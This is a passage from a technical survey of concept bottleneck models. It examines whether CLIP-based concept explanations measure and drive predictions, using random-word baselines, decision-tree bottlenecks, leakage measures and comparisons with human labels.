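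Even then, random words did much better than guessing. One reason is that concept scores are usually graded rather than yes or no. A trained layer could give "bird pizza" a score of 0.2 for one species, 0.5 for another and 0.8 for a third, and the final layer could use those scores to tell all three apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a classifier that is highly accurate with only two active concepts, neither informative about the class.

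Random words also have meanings of their own, which may affect the images they are matched with. De Santis and colleagues put "bird" in front of each word to make the detector or GPT-4.1 more likely to find the concept in some images. An annotator deciding which birds look like "bird pizza" might choose those with red and yellow feathers, which would help identify the species.

### Splitting the decision into steps

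*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a decision tree. Each node has its own concepts and uses them only to choose between its branches. In one example, the tree first separates animals from vehicles, then narrows the animals to domesticated ones, and finally picks out the cat.

The method builds the tree by averaging CLIP's image vectors for each class and grouping classes whose averages are similar. It then merges nodes until only a few remain, usually four. Candidate concepts for a node come from the lists that a language model wrote for the classes below it, and a selection step uses labelled images to keep the most useful ones.

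For an image vector $v$, the probability of moving from node $n$ to branch $j$ is

$$p_{n \to j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{W_n T_n v}{\tau_n}\right)$$

where the rows of $T_n$ are the text vectors of the node's concepts, $W_n$ holds the trained weights, and the trained number $\tau_n$ controls how decisive the choice is. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The score of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a trained correction for that class. If the probabilities were 0.9 for animal, 0.8 for domesticated and 0.7 for cat, the product would be about 0.50.

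Proposition 4.1 of the paper compares how many random concepts the two designs need. It assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly from the image vectors:

- In a flat bottleneck, the classes stay separable with high probability once the number of random concepts is on the order of $d$.
- In a tree with $m$ nodes, every node needs on the order of $d$ random concepts to keep its own branches separable. The total is on the order of $md$, or $m$ times as many.

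The factor $m$ comes from giving each node different concepts. If every node used the same $d$ random concepts, each node could still separate its branches, and the tree would need no more concepts than the flat bottleneck. The protection therefore comes from limiting the concepts, and the tree is a way to do that. Many tasks also require fewer than on the order of $d$ concepts, since 64 random phrases already give nearly 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 512 dimensions.

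The experiments on CIFAR-10 used a tree with four nodes and phrases of one to five dictionary words. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Random phrases in total | Flat bottleneck | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46 | 30.11 |
| 16 | 72.02 | 41.90 |
| 32 | 84.01 | 60.76 |
| 64 | 89.78 | 75.95 |
| 128 | 91.26 | 86.30 |
| 256 | 92.25 | 88.94 |
| 512 | 92.63 | 90.39 |

Random phrases do much worse in the tree than in a flat bottleneck with the same total number of phrases, especially when there are few of them. Splitting 60 phrases among more nodes lowered accuracy from 88.41% with one node to 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine. The gap largely disappears when each node gets as many phrases as the whole flat bottleneck. With 64 phrases per node, the tree reached 88.94%, compared with 89.68% for a flat bottleneck with 64 phrases.

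Penalizing the weights of a flat bottleneck, instead of using a tree, also made random phrases fail. With 60 random phrases, accuracy fell from 84.53% at the weakest penalty tested to below 40% at the strongest.

With real concepts, the tree loses little or no accuracy compared with the flat bottleneck. The next table compares real concepts with random phrases in both designs, using the same total number of concepts in each. UCF-101 shows human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small images from 200 ImageNet classes. The real concepts in the flat bottleneck come from LaBo.

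| Dataset | Concepts | Random, flat | Random, tree | Real, flat | Real, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 76.46 | 90.93 | 91.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 62.00 | 70.98 | 72.29 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15 | 72.76 | 84.62 | 84.60 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23 | 47.08 | 65.13 | 65.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78 | 64.89 | 69.86 | 70.79 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.82 | 69.61 | 72.86 | 72.88 |

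The tree widens the gap between real and random concepts on every dataset, but on the larger ones random phrases still do almost as well as real concepts. On ImageNet, they reach 69.61%, only 3.27 points below real concepts. The ImageNet tree has five nodes, so each node has about 200 concepts, far more than a person could check.

Part of the gap also comes from concept selection, because the real concepts were selected using labelled images and the random phrases apparently were not. When *Concept Flow Models* drew real concepts at random instead, accuracy in the tree was 81.25% on CIFAR-10, 81.79% on UCF-101 and 57.54% on CUB. With selection, accuracy in the same series of tests was 92.26%, 85.44% and 65.79%. Selection therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap between random phrases and selected real concepts on CIFAR-10, 44% on CUB and 29% on UCF-101. The rest of the gap is better evidence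 for the value of relevant text, because neither the random phrases nor the randomly drawn real concepts went through selection.

Short training may also have put random phrases at a disadvantage. On CUB, 400 of them reached 52.23% in the flat bottleneck, whereas 512 random words reached 64.79% in Yan and colleagues' experiments with the same encoder. *Concept Flow Models* stopped training after five passes through the data without improvement, or after 200 passes at most, compared with 5,000 for Yan and colleagues. Longer training could narrow the gap in the tree as well.

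## Whether the named concepts explain the prediction

An explanation could still be correct even if random words give the same accuracy as the named concepts. If a classifier labels an image "cardinal" and the explanation is red plumage, that explanation involves three separate claims, and the random-word experiments test only one.

| Claim | In the cardinal example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
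| Accuracy | The classifier is more accurate because "red plumage" is a relevant phrase | Replace the phrase with random text and measure accuracy |
| Measurement | The score is high for birds with red plumage and low for others | Compare the scores with human labels |
| Dependence | The classifier answers "cardinal" because this score is high | Change the score and watch the prediction |

The random-word results are evidence against the accuracy claim for DCLIP and for bottlenecks with long concept lists, though tests without class names and tests with short lists give the claim some support. The random-word results don't test the measurement or dependence claims, because replacing "red plumage" with random words can't show what the "red plumage" score measured.

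A faithful classifier and one built on nonsense phrases can therefore be equally accurate. In the earlier example, two random phrases gave the cardinal and the pelican exactly the same scores as three named bird features did. Only the named features could be measuring what they describe, but high accuracy is not evidence that they do, because nonsense phrases can produce the same accuracy.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the name because the prediction relies on the image entirely through the concept scores. The dependence claim is therefore true by definition for all the scores together, but an explanation usually singles out a few of them.

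### Different explanations for identical predictions

When a bottleneck has more concepts than the image vector has dimensions, different weights can give the same predictions but different explanations. Suppose the class "scarlet ibis" has three concepts with two-dimensional vectors: "long bill" is (1, 0), "red plumage" is (0, 1) and "lives in mangroves" is (1, 1)/√2. For an image with the vector (0.6, 0.8), the concept scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99. The next table shows how much each concept contributes to the class score under three sets of weights.

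| Weights | Long bill | Red plumage | Lives in mangroves | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (−1, −1, 2√2) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With the first set of weights, the classifier recognises the ibis by its bill and plumage. With the second, it relies only on mangroves, and with the third, the long bill and red plumage count against the ibis. Any given image gets the same class score under all three sets, because the weighted sum of the text vectors is (1, 1) each time.

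In general, if $T$ holds the $k$ text vectors as rows and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, we can add any vector $n$ with $T^\top n = 0$ without changing a single prediction:

$$(w_c + n) \cdot (Tv) = w_c \cdot (Tv) + (T^\top n) \cdot v = w_c \cdot (Tv)$$

Such vectors form a space of at least $k - d$ dimensions. For LaBo's 10,000 bird concepts and 512-dimensional image vectors, that leaves at least 9,488 degrees of freedom for each species.

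These classifiers give the same class scores on every test image, but they respond differently when a concept score is edited by hand. Raising the mangrove score by 0.1 leaves the class score unchanged with the first set of weights, and raises it by 0.14 with the second and 0.28 with the third. No image produces these edited combinations, because the mangrove score is always the sum of the other two scores, divided by √2. The dependence claim is therefore true or false only for a particular set of weights, and all three sets have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

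Even with a short list of concepts, different weights can produce the same predictions, because only the differences between class scores affect the prediction. In the first section's example, red plumage had a weight of 2 for cardinal and −1 for pelican, and contributed 1.6 to the cardinal's score. Subtracting 2 from both weights changes no prediction, but red plumage now contributes nothing to the cardinal's score and −2.4 to the pelican's. Explanations that compare two classes avoid this problem, since red plumage raises the cardinal's score relative to the pelican's by 2.4 with either set of weights.

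A sparsity penalty usually determines which weights the classifier learns, but it depends only on their size. The common penalty favors the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the ibis example, the sums are 2, 1.41 and 4.83, so the penalty selects "lives in mangroves", the only concept that describes a habitat rather than the bird. It would also select "boy champagne" if that phrase had the same vector. A penalty on squared weights would instead use all three concepts, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

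The choice of concepts can also depend on how the method scales its scores. If the mangrove scores were half as large, that concept would need a weight of 2.83, and the sparsity penalty would lead the method to select the bill and plumage instead. An explanation with a low NEC is therefore short enough to read, but it may still be wrong.

DCLIP has no trained weights, so it avoids this ambiguity. Its weak point is the measurement claim, because every descriptor's score also reflects how well the image matches the class name.

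### Information leakage

A classifier can depend on a concept's score without depending on the concept itself if the score also contains other information about the class. Researchers call this information leakage, and described it in concept bottleneck models with human-labelled concepts before language-model concept lists became common.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays, using ten medical concepts such as bone spurs. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept each and compared each one with a predictor that received that concept's true value. If a bottleneck's score measured only its concept, it could hardly predict severity better than the true value.

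When the concept scores and the final layer were trained together, a single concept's score predicted severity better on average than the concept's true value did. The average error across the ten concepts was 0.47 with the score and 0.69 with the true value. A jointly trained bottleneck with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one score contained almost as much information about severity as all ten. When the two parts were trained independently, the average error with a single score was 0.68, close to that of the true values.

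Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate the parts of an image that affect a score, on CUB photographs. The score for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, even with independent training. This may be because their concept labels were the same for every training image of a species, so anything that identified the species also predicted its wing pattern. But they warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

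Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in images of handwritten digits. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still predicted whether the digit was odd or even from the first network's two concept scores, with 69% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing.

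It could do so because a concept score is graded. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the score reflects the difference even when the answer is always "no".

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, two years before Yan and colleagues tried random words. Each concept was a random plane through the space of pixel values, and an image's label for that concept was the side of the plane it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones. The figures are accuracies in percent.

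| Random concepts | True yes-or-no values | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76 | 59.16 |
| 10 | 73.29 | 82.69 |
| 50 | 78.18 | 89.68 |
| 100 | 78.27 | 92.39 |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99%. As with random words, a longer list of meaningless concepts preserves more information about the image.

Replacing graded scores with yes-or-no answers removes some of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports that this change lowered accuracy to about 50% on two-class tasks whose concepts were designed to be uninformative. Recording only which side of each random plane an image falls on still gave 78% accuracy, because the side depends on the shape of the digit. Yes-or-no answers can stop a score from revealing more than its concept's value, but that value can still help the prediction when the concept is meaningless.

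Bottlenecks that use CLIP's scores directly have even less protection against a concept's score carrying information about other features. The scores are graded, and nobody trained the "red plumage" score on labels for red plumage. It is the image's position along one direction in CLIP's embedding space, and that position can depend on the background or the bird's shape as well as its colour.

### Correct concepts with extra information

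A score can predict its concept perfectly and still leak other information about the image. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute this to the usual training objective, which requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else. They allow a concept to be represented by several numbers instead of one, and in the worst case those numbers could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

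To fix this, they add a penalty that makes the score predictable from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so two birds with red plumage should get similar scores even if they differ in other ways. The penalty requires concept labels, which label-free bottlenecks are designed to avoid.

Leakage also makes corrections by hand unreliable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may store this information in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the classifier's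 information about spread as well.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the score, $c_i$ is the true concept and $y$ is the class. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A second measure compares how much the scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

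They compared pairs of bottlenecks with nearly the same results to show that accuracy doesn't always reveal leakage. On one synthetic dataset, two models predicted 99.3% and 99.5% of the concepts correctly and had class accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When the true concepts replaced the models' concept scores, the first model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, while the second fell 30.1 percentage points short. The second model had learned to rely on information in its scores that the true concepts didn't contain.

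Across eight datasets, the correlation between the class-leakage measure and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 on CUB. Leakage therefore predicts failures of correction fairly well.

The measure can miss leakage when a score also measures its concept badly. If a "red plumage" score loses some information about plumage but gains as much class information from the background, the difference is zero. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead estimate $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information about the class that the scores add once the true concepts are known. This should detect the background information in the example. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. When they reduced the leakage, the estimates fell as expected in nearly all settings.

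### Label-free concepts compared with human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tests the measurement claim for label-free bottlenecks most directly, by comparing their scores with human labels. All methods used the same expert-written concepts, so an irrelevant or invented concept could not cause a poor result. The datasets were Shapes3d (detecting a red pill in synthetic scenes), CelebA (predicting gender from faces) and CUB.

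The next table gives three measures between 0 and 1. Label F1 combines precision and recall for the classes. Concept AUC measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above images without it. Leakage compares how well the scores and the human labels predict the class, starting with the least relevant concepts. It counts only the cases in which the scores do better.

| Dataset | Method | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
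|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Trained on human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Trained on human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Trained on human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
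| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Label-free CBM predicts the classes about as well as the bottleneck trained on human labels, but its concept scores agree with those labels much less on all three datasets. This is strong evidence against the measurement claim for Label-free CBM and shows that good predictions don't require well-measured concepts. VLG-CBM is the exception on CUB, where its concept AUC is 0.79.

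The AUC figures are safer to use for comparing methods than to read as absolute values. Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that the scores mostly rank images backwards, which is hard to believe for an average over 112 bird concepts.

Label-free CBM can have almost zero leakage on CUB and still measure its concepts poorly, because the leakage measure counts only class information beyond what the human labels provide, and those labels probably come close to identifying the species on their own. On this dataset, Label-free CBM also starts from a network already trained to recognise the birds. LaBo, which doesn't, has a label F1 of only 0.27.

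Some of the error comes from the models that supply the concept labels. On CUB, CLIP's labels had an average precision of 0.53 and recall of 0.58 against human labels, compared with 0.97 and 0.90 for Grounding DINO, the detector that VLG-CBM uses. On Shapes3d, CLIP's figures were 0.32 and 0.30, even though the concepts are simple colours and shapes. The paper suggests that CLIP does poorly there because synthetic scenes differ too much from its training images.

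### The case for allowing leakage

Some researchers consider leakage useful, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. An animal classifier without the concept "scales" may struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the final layer some other way. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is acceptable, and often necessary, if it fills such gaps while the named concepts keep a separate part of the representation, and calls this benign leakage.

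To encourage it, he adds a training term that penalises wrong predictions when the true concept values replace the scores. The classifier then has to respond correctly to the named concepts, but it can also use other information in the image.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model could use only those concepts, and the other also had 500 unnamed activations through which information could leak.

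| Measure | With 500 unnamed activations | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

For each species, the two models had an average of 4.31 concepts in common among their five largest weights. Two concepts-only models trained from different random starting points had 4.45 in common. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.01. The leaky model also became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga supplied true concept values, so he sees no clear sense in which it is less interpretable.

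In this model, the scores for the named concepts match human labels, and correcting the scores improves the predictions. These results support the claims that the scores measure the concepts and that the predictions depend on them, but they don't show that the concepts explain the whole prediction. The unnamed activations add 25.7 percentage points of accuracy, and 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. He accepts that such explanations are partial and argues that a concepts-only model can't fully explain the class either if its list of concepts is incomplete.

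The argument is harder to apply to bottlenecks built on CLIP scores. Leakage is benign only if part of the representation contains the named concept and can change separately from the rest. LaBo represents each concept as a single number, so a user who changes the score for "red plumage" also changes everything else mixed into it.

### The case for descriptions

Named descriptions may have advantages that accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure. In *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning*, Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023) argue that descriptions filter out irrelevant differences between images. A photograph and a sketch of a pelican have different image vectors, but both should match "long bill". A classifier trained on description scores could therefore work better on new kinds of images.

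Their method collects several language-model descriptions per class, scores each image against them, and uses a sparse classifier to select the useful ones. They report that these scores vary less between kinds of images than ordinary image vectors do and compress the input better. Combined with fine-tuning, the method outperformed earlier fine-tuning approaches on both familiar and shifted test images.

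This supports a broader version of the accuracy claim, that meaning helps on unfamiliar images. A fair control would apply the same selection to random phrases, because selecting a few directions can remove irrelevant variation whatever the phrases mean, while a list long enough to preserve the whole image vector removes none. Random text also improved zero-shot accuracy on sketches and artistic renditions, so better results on unfamiliar images are not by themselves evidence that meaning helps.

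There is also some evidence for the measurement claim. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, real descriptors grouped similar images together much better than random text did. Meaningful names also let people check an explanation. A person can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has red plumage, but has no way to find a mistake in a score for "boy champagne".

### Descriptions that CLIP scores highly

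The descriptions that match images best in CLIP are often not visual descriptions. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write texts with high similarity to the images of each class, with a penalty that kept its writing close to the original model's so that the texts stayed readable. They did this for CLIP and six related models on six datasets, then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions.

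A description is considered spurious if it adds no information about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. For CLIP on Flowers102, 45% of the descriptions were spurious, and 64% of the rest gave only non-visual information, such as where a species lives. So only about a fifth of the descriptions mentioned what the flower looks like. The full set still raised accuracy from 63.31% with the 80 standard templates to 73.65%.

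Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the new descriptions beat the templates in 33. These are the results for the six models that improved on Oxford Pets:

| Model | Templates | New descriptions | Informative descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.68 | 88.34 | 61.73% |
| ALIGN | 82.56 | 86.86 | 68.76% |
| MetaCLIP | 87.84 | 91.42 | 32.22% |
| CLIPA | 91.93 | 93.87 | 26.70% |
| SigLIP | 92.10 | 94.49 | 18.70% |
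| EVA | 91.80 | 94.52 | 0.00% |

EVA gained 2.72 points from descriptions with no information about the breeds, more than SigLIP or CLIPA gained from some informative ones. This counts against the accuracy claim and fits the averaging explanation, because a caption like "Click to enlarge" normally also contains the class name. It also suggests that uninformative text can help newer encoders such as SigLIP. But the language model learned which texts to write from labelled images, so the prompts are not random and some of the gain may come from the labels.

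The experiment doesn't show that CLIP uses these phrases to tell classes apart. The training used only similarity to a class's own images, not the difference from other classes, so it favoured phrases that match most web photographs. For example, "Click to enlarge" could raise the score of every flower class equally.

The non-visual descriptions are a more serious problem for the measurement claim. A photograph of a bobolink seldom shows that the species lives in North America, yet CLIP can give that description a high score, probably because similar captions accompanied photographs of similar birds in its training data. The score then reflects the bird's appearance or its name. Someone who sees "North American bird" listed as the reason for a prediction would wrongly conclude that the classifier had found evidence of the habitat in the photograph.
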